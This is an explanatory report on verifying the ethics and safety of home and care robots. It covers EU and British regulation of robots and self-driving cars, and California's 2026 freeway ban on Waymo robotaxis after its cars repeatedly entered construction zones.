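Developers first look for groups that bear risks and get nothing in return, such as taxi drivers who lose their jobs without compensation. If they cannot correct this, they should not deploy the service. They then check whether it would deepen existing inequalities, for example by being hard for disabled people to use.

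Finally, specialists and representatives of the groups affected discuss what remains. They repeatedly compare their judgements about the case with general principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until everyone can accept it. Philosophers call this method *reflective equilibrium*. Porter and colleagues recommend that an independent person, such as an ethicist, attend the discussion so that the richest and most powerful parties don't dominate it.

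Proofs and enforcement tests would support only some of the claims on which this argument rests. A proof that the taxi's software stops the car whenever a passenger asks would help to show that the service respects autonomy, but not that taxi drivers get a fair deal. Setting out the whole argument lets a critic see which claim each piece of evidence supports and challenge the weakest claim.

Porter and colleagues note that the standard is higher than much proposed regulation, though what the law requires is a separate matter. Someone still has to judge whether an objection is reasonable, and a company that wants to launch a taxi service has an interest in finding objections unreasonable. Porter and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no settled way to measure psychological harm or limits on autonomy, and that nobody has yet applied their template to a real system. The template shows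 what developers would have to argue, but not that any robot can meet the standard.

### Misheard answers and missing rules

A robot can follow a rule perfectly and still do the wrong thing because it has misunderstood the situation. Suppose an unconscious woman is lying near a television, and the robot mistakes the newsreader's voice for her reply. It concludes that she is responsive but has not agreed to a call for help, so the revised rule forbids it to make one. If it made this mistake with one unconscious person in ten, it would leave those people without help while complying with the rule every time.

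One approach is to check the robot's decisions separately from its perception. Dennis, Michael Fisher and their collaborators study systems whose ethical rules are written as explicit instructions to a decision-making program, which a model checker can examine. The model checker can then prove that if the robot believes a person has fallen and is unresponsive, it will call for help. Engineers have to test separately how often the robot's beliefs are correct, because a proof about its decisions doesn't reduce the number of falls it misreads.

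Developers can still design the decision to allow for such errors. Suppose that failing to call help for an unconscious person is 99 times as bad as calling help for someone who has refused it. By the threshold rule given earlier, the robot should then hold back only if it is more than 99% sure that the refusal is genuine. ALMI's rule has no such threshold, because it treats assent as either true or false.

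*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes SLEEC rules based on fuzzy logic, which lets a condition be partly true. For example, a muttered "I'm all right, I think" might count as a refusal to degree 0.6. This is closer to how people talk, but a degree of truth is not the probability that the robot's interpretation is right, so engineers would still have to test how often it misunderstands.

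Rules will also miss cases. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) observes that what seems obviously reasonable to a person is very hard to write down as requirements for a machine, and that some properties may be undecidable, so no procedure could settle them in every case. In De Sanctis and colleagues' scheme, a robot counts as behaving ethically whenever none of its rules calls for action. This assumes that the rules are complete, and if one is missing, the software cannot tell bad conduct from good.

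Two methods should help find missing rules sooner. At the 2019 seminar, the philosopher Thomas Powers proposed that engineers add a rule whenever a robot gains a capability that threatens a moral value. Eder's group was developing a game in which members of the public invent difficult situations for self-driving cars. Neither method can show that no rules are missing, so a robot still needs a safe fallback, such as calling a human operator, when it meets an unfamiliar situation.

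The people who write the rules may also disagree. Feng and colleagues mention a dressing robot that closes the curtains to protect privacy, and a claustrophobic patient who insists on keeping them open. An exception for that patient solves the problem, because only one person's privacy is at stake. Conflicts between people are harder to resolve, as when a resident wants the robot's camera on and a visitor wants it off. Calinescu and colleagues call for better methods of negotiating such conflicts, and accept that a project may have to stop if people cannot agree. But without the robot, someone who lives alone may have nobody to notice a fall.

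Morris and colleagues suggest identifying which parts of law, ethics and policy developers can safely turn into settings for a machine, and leaving the rest to human judgement. For ALMI, the time limit after a smoke alarm can probably be a setting. Whether a confused person's refusal should stand may need human judgement, in which case the robot should connect her to someone who can talk to her.

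### Robots that learn

Model checking works best when a robot's decisions follow explicit steps. A robot foundation model instead relies on a very large number of numerical values learned from examples. It may have no identifiable step that checks whether a person has assented, in which case a rule about assent has nothing to refer to. Developers can train the model on examples that do and do not comply with the rules, as Calinescu and colleagues recommend, but this makes compliance more likely and does not guarantee it.

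Engineers can put limits around a learned model without explaining how it works. Andrea Aler Tubella described one version of this approach at the 2019 seminar. Her group turns moral values into norms that constrain a system's inputs and outputs, then monitors both, without needing to understand what happens in between. De Sanctis and colleagues' enforcement software also allows the robot to use machine learning.

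Enforcement software should work fairly well for distinct actions, such as making a phone call, unlocking a door or sharing a medical record. A small program can block each action until certain conditions hold, and a model checker can verify that program. Enforcement works less well for continuous movement. Software can cap the speed and force of an arm, but it cannot easily distinguish a hand steadying someone by the shoulder from one holding her down. The enforcement software may also rely on the robot's own perception, as De Sanctis and colleagues' does. If the camera misses a person on the floor, neither the robot nor the enforcement software will respond to her.

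Testing therefore matters more for these robots than for robots with explicit decision rules. The tests of foundation models described earlier measured whether robots completed tasks. The results are relevant to safety because a robot that cannot find a covered object might also overlook a person under a blanket. But a robot could complete every task and still break norms. To test whether a robot follows norms, testers have to create situations in which following an instruction would break a rule, such as a visitor asking the robot for a patient's medical file.

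If a robot may break a given rule in no more than one in 100 situations where the rule applies, testers need 299 trials without a violation, as they did for the vase. Nine rules would require 2,691 trials, and testers might have to repeat them all after an update to the model. A company could run that many in simulation, but it would first have to show that its simulated falls and refusals are realistic enough for the results to hold in a real home.

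## What do the law and technical standards ask of a robot, and what does compliance prove?

European law requires the maker of a home robot to look for dangers, reduce them and take responsibility for the result, but no European law specifies how many trials the maker must run. The law also gives people a claim to compensation if the robot injures them.

In an invented case, a company begins selling a one-armed, wheeled robot in the EU in March 2027. The robot fetches and carries things for people who have trouble walking. One night the following winter, it turns in a dark hallway and knocks over its 79-year-old owner, who breaks his hip. Three EU laws largely determine what the company had to do beforehand and what the man can do now. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers the robot's design and the checks before sale. The AI Act (2024) sets rules for machine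 learning, and the Product Liability Directive (2024) covers compensation.

| Law | What it governs here | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Physical safety and checks before sale | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act | Machine learning that keeps people safe | By 2 August 2028, through new machinery rules |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for injury and damage | To products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |

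### A machine, an appliance or a medical device?

The Machinery Regulation covers almost anything with a motor and linked moving parts, but it excludes household appliances for domestic use, such as robot vacuum cleaners, if they already fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. The European Commission's guide to the older machinery directive took "household appliances" to mean machines for housekeeping, such as cleaning and cooking. Clearing a table might count as housekeeping, but bringing someone medication does not obviously count, and many home robots will do both.

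If the company advertises the robot as compensating for a disability, the robot may instead count as a medical device. A separate law then requires outside assessment of all but the lowest-risk devices. A robot that mainly assists a person and is sold without medical claims probably counts as machinery, and the rest of this example assumes that it does.

### From risk assessment to CE mark

The company has to work out how people will use and foreseeably misuse the robot. It then lists the hazards and estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be. It must first remove hazards through design where it can, then add protection against the remaining danger, and only then rely on warnings. For example, it cannot just tell users in the manual to keep the hallway lit if a slower robot or a sensor that works in the dark would prevent collisions.

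Several of the detailed requirements address problems that researchers have found with robots:

- The robot must not drop what it is holding in a way that endangers people, even if the power fails.
- Errors in its control software must not create a hazardous situation.
- Designers should avoid monitoring that demands long concentration, which is the task Bainbridge thought people could not perform.
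- A robot with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within its defined task and space and, where relevant, tell people what it is about to do and why.

The regulation sets no numerical limits for these goals, such as how often a robot may fail to detect a person. If current technology cannot meet a goal, the maker must come as close as it can.

Once the company is satisfied that the robot complies, it signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for that compliance, and attaches the CE mark. EU countries may not then obstruct the robot's sale on grounds that the regulation covers. The company must keep the technical documents for ten years.

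### What the standards add

Technical standards supply much of the missing detail. Committees write them, and companies choose whether to follow them, but some have legal weight. If the Commission has listed a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Engineers call such a standard a *harmonised standard*. A company that doesn't follow it has to show compliance in some other way.

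| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and the workplaces built around them | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | First published in 2014; ISO's revision extends it to service robots generally |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must actively balance | ISO had begun work by 2025 |
| BS 8611 | Ethical hazards | Guidance from 2016, revised in 2023 |
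| IEEE 7001 | Levels of transparency | Published in 2022 |

ISO 13482 is the closest match for the home robot because it covers robots that fetch things, physically assist people or carry them. ISO 10218 is written for workplaces where an employer can train the staff and control who comes near the machine, so a factory arm's compliance with it is little evidence that the arm would be safe in a kitchen.

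Older standards may not cover the newer legal requirements. Officials were reviewing about 670 standards for use under the new regulation, according to the draft minutes of an April meeting (European Commission, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026). They planned to attach restrictions to any that did not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A company that fully complied with a 2014 standard might therefore have shown that its robot will not tip over, but not that its camera software recognises people.

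Existing rules fit humanoid robots poorly. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop that acts as fast as possible without creating additional risks, and it generally requires a machine to cut power to its motors once it has stopped. A wheeled robot can easily do both, but a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power and could land on the person who pressed the button. The regulation allows some machines to stay powered while a monitored stop holds them still. This would help a humanoid that is standing normally, but not one whose balance software has failed. ISO 25785-1, which is unfinished, covers balancing machines only in industry, so humanoids in the home would still lack a standard of their own after it is completed.

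BS 8611, a British guide, applies the methods of safety assessment to ethics. Designers look for hazards such as deception, loss of privacy and over-dependence on the robot, judge how serious each one is, and reduce the risk. Following the guide would prompt the company to ask whether customers who rely on its robot might stop seeing their neighbours. The guide only makes recommendations, so it has no test that a robot can pass or fail.

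IEEE 7001 grades a robot's transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For users, level 1 requires clear information about how the robot behaves in typical situations. At level 3, the robot can explain what it has just done, and at level 4 it can explain what it would do in a situation the user describes. The standard does not specify which level a robot should reach. Because it grades only transparency, a robot that keeps bumping into people could still get a good grade if it clearly explains why.

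### When may the maker check its own work?

For most machines, the maker does the whole assessment. The Machinery Regulation lists two groups of exceptions. Makers of products in the first group, such as certain saws and presses, may do their own assessment only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Makers of products in the second, shorter group must always use a *notified body*, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products. The second group includes machine-learning systems that ensure safety and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

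Robots as such are on neither list. Who assesses the home robot therefore depends on how it avoids hitting people.

| How the robot protects people | Who assesses that protection |
|---|---|
| A laser scanner with fixed rules stops the wheels | The maker |
| The scanner does this, and a learned model only plans routes | The maker |
| A learned model detects people, stops the robot and keeps adapting after sale | A notified body |
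| A learned model does the same, but the maker fixed it before sale | Unclear |

(If another firm sells the scanner as a separate safety component, that firm has its own assessment to complete.)

Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and that most machine-learning systems adapt during training but not after deployment. It is therefore unclear whether the term covers the most common kind of system. The Commission is preparing a guide, but it will not be binding. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, reports in its *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (updated November 2026) that the drafts on AI safety functions still lacked full approval and that those on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. The company in the example could sell its robot in March 2027 after declaring compliance itself, while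 a competitor with the same software paid for an outside assessment.

Even a notified body would assess only the robot's embedded learning system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), guidance that these bodies write for themselves. Under the usual procedure, the body examines the design and issues a certificate valid for up to five years, and the maker checks that later units match. The maker would still assess the wheels, arm and battery. This division could hide a fault in how the parts work together. For example, a detector that recognises a person a metre away is adequate on a robot that stops within half a metre, but not on one that needs a metre and a half.

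Manufacturers' associations asked the European Commission to delay outside assessment of learning systems until at least 24 months after the guide settles the matter. The trade union confederation ETUC opposed this. Separately, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked to delay the cybersecurity requirements because the necessary standards would not be ready until late 2026. In April, the Commission expected no such delay. When the EU amended the regulation in July, it left the starting date at 20 January 2027.

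The manufacturers' complaint is fair, because a duty that nobody can interpret is more likely to produce paperwork than to improve safety. But a delay would leave manufacturers to judge machine-learned safety systems by themselves during the years when everyone has the least experience with them. Publishing a clear definition would do more good than delaying the duty or starting it on time without one.

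### The AI Act reaches machines by another route

Under the original AI Act, a learned safety system in a machine that needed outside assessment would have counted as "high-risk", and its maker would have had to meet the Act's own rules, including those on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed this. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force on 27 July, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

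The amendment took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. High-risk AI in other regulated products has the same deadline, a year later than the Act first planned. The deadline is 2 December 2027 for AI in a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes emotion recognition. A home robot designed to read its owner's mood might also fall under those rules.

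The robot in the hallway would therefore go on sale about 17 months before the AI requirements have to apply. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, call this period a limbo. Manufacturers can meanwhile use standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. A control error that endangers someone would still break the machinery rules. Until 2028, the company would mainly escape the AI Act's duties to manage its training data, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents.

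The Digital Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". An AI system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for convenience, automation or better performance do not count. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) describe draft Commission guidelines on classifying such systems, but the draft dates from May, before the change became law.

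An AI emergency brake clearly remains a safety component, since its purpose is to prevent injury. The camera software on the home robot is harder to classify. The company could call it a navigation aid and name a simple bumper as the safety system. That would be reasonable if the bumper alone could protect a frail man. Otherwise, the robot would fail the general machinery requirements, but perhaps nobody outside the company would find out until it had seriously injured him.

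### What did the robot record?

To make a claim, the man needs to know what happened, but he remembers only the fall. The robot may have failed to see him, seen him and failed to stop, or stopped correctly before he tripped over it.

Ståhl and Romani imagine a similar accident in a warehouse, where a forklift's AI brake fails to recognise a worker and neither the driver nor the safety representative has a record of what went wrong. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this problem. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data about their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Logs of safety software versions must be kept for five years. But the regulation requires these records only so that national authorities can check compliance, and it gives neither the forklift driver nor the robot's owner a right to see them. If a model fixed before sale doesn't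 count as self-evolving, the robot may not have to record its decisions.

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store what the robot sensed and the relevant parts of its internal state. New cars in the EU already carry event recorders, which save details such as speed and braking around a crash. Winfield and Jirotka's recorder would also help investigators work out why the robot acted as it did. After the hallway accident, they might learn from it that the software had classified the man as a coat stand. Investigators of the Tempe collision needed this kind of data, which the car had stored, to show that Uber's software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg.

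Unlike an aircraft's recorder, one in a home may film someone washing or arguing with their family. To protect privacy, the robot could keep only the last few minutes and save them when it detects a collision, but it would then lose the evidence whenever it failed to detect that it had hit someone. A button that lets the owner save the recording would help if he could reach it while lying on the floor. The machinery rules do not require a recorder this detailed, so the owner depends on whatever the company chose to store.

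### The claim for a broken hip

Under the Product Liability Directive, the man has to prove that the robot was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused it. He does not have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product. A visitor whom the robot knocked over could also claim, even without having bought anything.

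He might still be unable to prove a defect in learned software, so the directive makes proof easier. If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect if the robot failed to meet a safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he may need to show only that the robot was likely defective or that the defect likely caused his injury. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

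He generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the Machinery Regulation requires the robot's safety data to be kept for only one year. If he consults a lawyer after 18 months, the company may already have lawfully deleted the best evidence. It is doubtful whether a court would presume a defect from the company's failure to disclose data it no longer has. The company might also argue that it kept the data only for the authorities. His lawyer should ask for the recorded data within days of the fall.

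The directive is stricter about updates than the machinery rules are. Under the directive, the company remains liable for a defect that its own update introduces, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety, as long as the software is under its control. The machinery rules require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but that term covers only changes the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. A planned update that made the robot faster in hallways might not require a new assessment, even if it also made collisions more likely.

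Complying with the machinery rules would not defeat the man's claim. The company has a defence if a legal requirement caused the defect. In countries that allow it, the company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Following a voluntary standard is evidence in the company's favour, but it does not make the company immune from liability.

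If he wins, he can recover losses from his injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and from damage to his private property other than the robot itself. He cannot recover for embarrassment at being filmed, although data protection law might give him a separate claim. If the maker is outside the EU, he can claim against the importer. However, the directive does not require makers to carry insurance, so he would recover little from an uninsured start-up that went bankrupt.

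A claim that someone other than the maker was careless, such as a rental firm that ignored a warning, depends mostly on national law. The Commission proposed common EU rules to make such claims easier where AI is involved, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Self-driving cars in Britain

Unlike the rules for the home robot, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares the machine with a human doing the same job and establishes, before any accident, which company is responsible for the machine's behaviour.

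The Act requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall than they would otherwise be. This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes crashes by drunk and drowsy drivers. It is also harder to measure, because accident statistics don't show how careful drivers were. If careful drivers caused deaths at half the average rate, Kalra and Paddock's American figures imply that a fleet would need to drive about 550 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse, twice the distance needed for a comparison with the average driver.

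Before a vehicle can legally drive itself under the Act, a company has to become its *authorised self-driving entity*. The company must be reputable and financially sound, and it takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat, called the *user-in-charge*, cannot be guilty of offences such as speeding or dangerous driving that arise from how the vehicle drives. That person must still make sure the vehicle is insured and take over when it gives proper warning. If there is no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

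This arrangement avoids asking a person to supervise a machine and then blaming them when their attention lapses. But it would not have protected the supervisor in the Tempe collision, because the immunity covers only vehicles that are safe without anyone watching the road, and Uber's test car was not. The Act also makes it an offence for companies to withhold important safety information from the regulator, or to market a vehicle in a way likely to make people wrongly think it can drive itself. A product name like Autopilot could draw scrutiny under the second offence.

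A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in Britain would also have an easier claim than the man in the hallway. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. Britain has no comparable law for home robots, which fall under general rules on machinery and defective products.

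The Act became law in May 2024, but most of this scheme was not expected to operate before 2027. In June 2025, the government said companies could begin small passenger pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026, and that it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. The government still has to add detail to the safety principles, so companies cannot yet work out from the comparison with a careful driver exactly what evidence they need. California already requires companies to obtain a series of permits to operate.

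### What could the owner infer from the CE mark?

If the robot arrived at the man's house with its CE mark and documents in order, he could reasonably infer that the company had considered the familiar dangers of machines, such as electric shocks, trapped fingers and battery fires. Engineers have dealt with these for decades, and the standards reflect many past accidents. He would also have the company's name and address. An authority could demand its technical documents and, if necessary, its source code, and could order a recall. Nickel thinks an ordinary user can understand this kind of evidence, because the maker faces consequences if the product fails.

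He could learn much less from the mark about whether the robot could detect him in the dark. The company might have assessed its own learned detector under rules that were still unclear. Self-declaration has some value, since a false declaration can bring penalties, and breaking a safety requirement makes a company more likely to lose a lawsuit. But those consequences usually follow an injury, and a start-up that needs its first sales to survive may not give them much weight. A notified body has less reason to overlook problems, although the maker pays its fees.

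Anyone relying on a notified body's approval should be particularly careful about inferring what it covers from the robot's advertising. In guidance about emission data, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advises its members that sales literature is not part of the technical file they examine. A notified body could therefore approve a detector for use in well-lit rooms without seeing a brochure that shows the robot working in the dark.

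Under the Machinery Regulation, if an authority finds that a robot meets every requirement but still endangers people, the authority must make the company remove the risk, withdraw the robot or recall it. Compliance is therefore better evidence that a company has dealt with known hazards than that the robot is safe enough for a particular home.

Compliance is even weaker evidence about ethics. The machinery rules mention the psychological stress of working close to a machine, but they contain nothing like the SLEEC rule about a person who refuses a call for help. A robot that ignored its owner's refusals could still carry the CE mark if doing so did not endanger him. Reading BS 8611 would have prompted the company to think about this, but the company was not required to read it.

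The man could still look for a notified body's identification number after the robot's CE mark. The number is there if the body took part in the required checks, but it may relate only to the detector. The most useful evidence would be the results of tests with frail people in dark hallways. If the company ran such tests, the results belong in its technical documentation. The regulation requires the company to show them to the authorities but does not require it to show them to him.

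## Can a safety record earn permission to operate? The case of driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, runs taxis in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas. The taxis have driven far enough for statisticians to compare them with human drivers, and by Waymo's count they are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes. Yet on 11 November 2026, California barred them from its freeways because they kept driving into construction zones. Whether the ban was reasonable depends on what California requires of driverless cars and on what the 82% figure covers.

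### How California grants a permit

In California, a driverless taxi service needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and how the cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. California DMV (2021) explained this division when it issued permits to Waymo and its rival Cruise. When the DMV approved changes to Waymo's operating area in November 2025, Waymo also had to ask the commission to update its permission.

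The DMV issues one permit for testing with a trained driver in the driver's seat, another for testing with nobody in it, and a deployment permit for commercial service. It rewrote the rules for all three in April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, calls the changes the most significant since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018.

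Under the new rules, a company must drive an ordinary car 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can test without one. That distance can expose a car that crashes often, but it is too short to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without a crash show only that the car crashes less than once in about 17,000 miles, while Kalra and Paddock's figures imply that human drivers have a reported crash about once in 530,000 miles.

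The rest of the application therefore matters more. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a description of the company's *safety case*, an assurance case limited to safety. It must cover, among other things, the intended use, the testing, the people who help the cars remotely and the investigation of incidents. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it. The company must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages, so an injured cyclist would be less likely than the man with the broken hip to face a company with no money.

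Each permit is limited to stated operating conditions. According to a 2025 list from the California DMV, one company could test in San Jose and Santa Clara only by day, at up to 50 miles per hour, and in weather no worse than light rain or similar conditions. A company must apply again to drive without a test driver on a new type of road. Draft deployment rules from the California DMV (2025) would also require companies to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside the declared conditions.

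### What companies must report

Companies must report crashes to the DMV whatever permit they hold, in the format that federal regulators use. They must also report the miles they drive, failures of the driving system, and every time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. Companies that are testing must report hard braking too. These reports replace an older count of how often the cars switched out of self-driving mode, which was similar to the count of driver interventions that Morris and colleagues criticised.

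Before the new rules required reports on stopped cars, the DMV learned of such stoppages only from the news and social media. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything or getting stuck does not clearly belong in any of these reports. A police officer who sees it can issue a notice, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car might injure someone. But the rules specify no penalty for such a notice, and there may be no officer present to issue one.

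### How Waymo compares its cars with people

The 82% figure comes from Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported that November (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, published an earlier version of the comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. Waymo's crash count comes from reports the company must file with federal regulators. The human rate comes from police records and estimates of traffic in the same areas. The researchers counted crashes regardless of fault, so if another driver hits a Waymo from behind while it waits at a red light, the crash counts against Waymo.

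Two adjustments make the comparison fairer, but critics can question them. Taxis often drive on busy central streets, where everyone crashes more, so the researchers give more weight to human crashes in the places where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate because people do not report every crash to the police. Federal regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which would make the true human rate about 1.47 times the recorded one. Some correction is justified because Waymo has to report even minor crashes. If the 2026 figure includes this same correction for unreported crashes, removing it entirely would still leave Waymo with about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

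The comparison therefore does not depend much on that assumption. But it measures Waymo against the average driver, and the advantage would be smaller against the "careful and competent" driver of the British standard, though nobody can say by how much.

Outsiders can examine the federal crash reports, but they depend on Waymo for much of the other data, including the miles driven. The closest thing to an outside check is a 2024 study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles, though it was not independent because researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re wrote it together. The study found two injury claims, where human drivers would have produced about 26. Compared only with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims. Liability claims depend on who was to blame, so they measure something different from crash reports,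 and it is reassuring that the two agree.

A long record is also evidence mainly about the cars and roads that produced it. Over those miles, Waymo has changed its software and vehicles and added new kinds of road. The 2025 comparison covered ordinary streets but not freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that freeway rides in Los Angeles began in November 2025 and stopped for two months in May 2026. Most of the miles in the 2026 analysis must therefore come from other roads, even if it includes some freeway driving.

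### What 270 million miles show about deaths

The distance driven is more than enough to compare injury rates. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% improvement, and Waymo claims a much larger one.

The distance is too short, however, to compare deaths reliably. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even a fleet that killed no one would have only about three fewer deaths, a difference that chance could easily explain. The table shows the highest death rate consistent with each possible result, at 95% confidence.

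| Deaths in 270 million miles | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 |

A record with no deaths would barely show that the cars were no worse than human drivers. The California State Assembly counts two deaths, across all companies, in crashes reported to federal regulators since 2021. With two deaths, the true death rate could be more than double the human rate or far below it, and a driverless car involved in a fatal crash did not necessarily cause it. The national rate is also an easy benchmark for a city taxi to beat, because it includes rural roads, where crashes are deadlier.

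The large fall in serious crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it is not proof, because a driverless car might kill people in ways that human drivers seldom do. For example, it might drive at speed past a row of cones towards a road crew, which a sober driver would rarely do.

### Into the closed lanes

On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on Bay Area freeways. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in several cities that week and said the pause was temporary (SFist, 2026). In June it recalled almost its entire fleet. Such a recall usually means a software update, so the cars need not go back to a factory. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported that cars had entered highway work zones at least 13 times, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported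 that cars had driven past signs saying a ramp was closed. Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July after saying it had updated the software and made other improvements.

The updates did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars running a *traffic break*, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

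On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. A DMV spokesman told KQED that these operations posed an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). He said the latest incidents had happened despite restrictions and corrections made after earlier ones in May.

The law defines an "imminent hazard" as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep running while officials investigate. The DMV must normally give 15 days' notice before it suspends a testing permit, but it must act immediately when it finds such a hazard. It does not have to wait for an injury or show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers on average.

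The order became public on 17 November. Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had offered freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The cars kept running on ordinary streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo also continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

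Waymo told ABC News that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything, and called the events "largely isolated incidents" (*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). That description is hard to accept because Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

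That recall, which Rivers reported on 30 November, covers all 4,488 of Waymo's cars. Waymo still had no permanent fix, so it had temporarily removed the cars' ability to use freeways. The other recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had corrected that fault with new software before it filed the notice.

### A good average and a bad exception

Eleven incidents in 40 days is a low rate for a company that gives half a million rides a week, about one in 260,000 rides. But most rides never go near a closed freeway lane, so that rate is almost no help in judging how the cars behave when they encounter one. Measuring that would require counting how many closures the cars encountered and how many they entered. Waymo may have those counts, but neither the company nor the DMV has included them in its public statements.

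A fleet can have an excellent overall record and still be much worse than human drivers in one setting. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 100 injury crashes and a driverless fleet has 18. The crashes might divide as follows (these numbers are invented, since Waymo's freeway incidents injured nobody).

| Where the crashes happen | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
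| Freeway construction zones | 1 | 5 |
| Everywhere else | 99 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | 18 |

The fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes overall but five times as many in construction zones. A passenger going only by the total would be right to take the taxi, even though a road worker would be right to want it off the freeway.

The problem of specificity that Lee and See described also applies to a state regulating driverless taxis. Just as an owner should trust the home robot with cups but not with wine glasses, California now lets Waymo drive on city streets but not on freeways. Until April 2026, the DMV could not make that distinction because its only penalties were suspending or revoking a permit. Under the new rules, it can calibrate its trust by restricting the number of cars, the hours, the area or the types of road, or by requiring a person in the car.

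The freeway ban only roughly matches the problem, which was how the cars handled closures and traffic control rather than freeways themselves. Most of the driving the DMV stopped was probably fine, and some of the risk remains because city streets also have road works and police officers. But a ban on entering closed lanes would have achieved nothing, since the cars entered them because they did not recognise or respond to the closures properly. A restriction works only if the car can reliably tell when it applies, and a car can look up on a map whether a road is a freeway.

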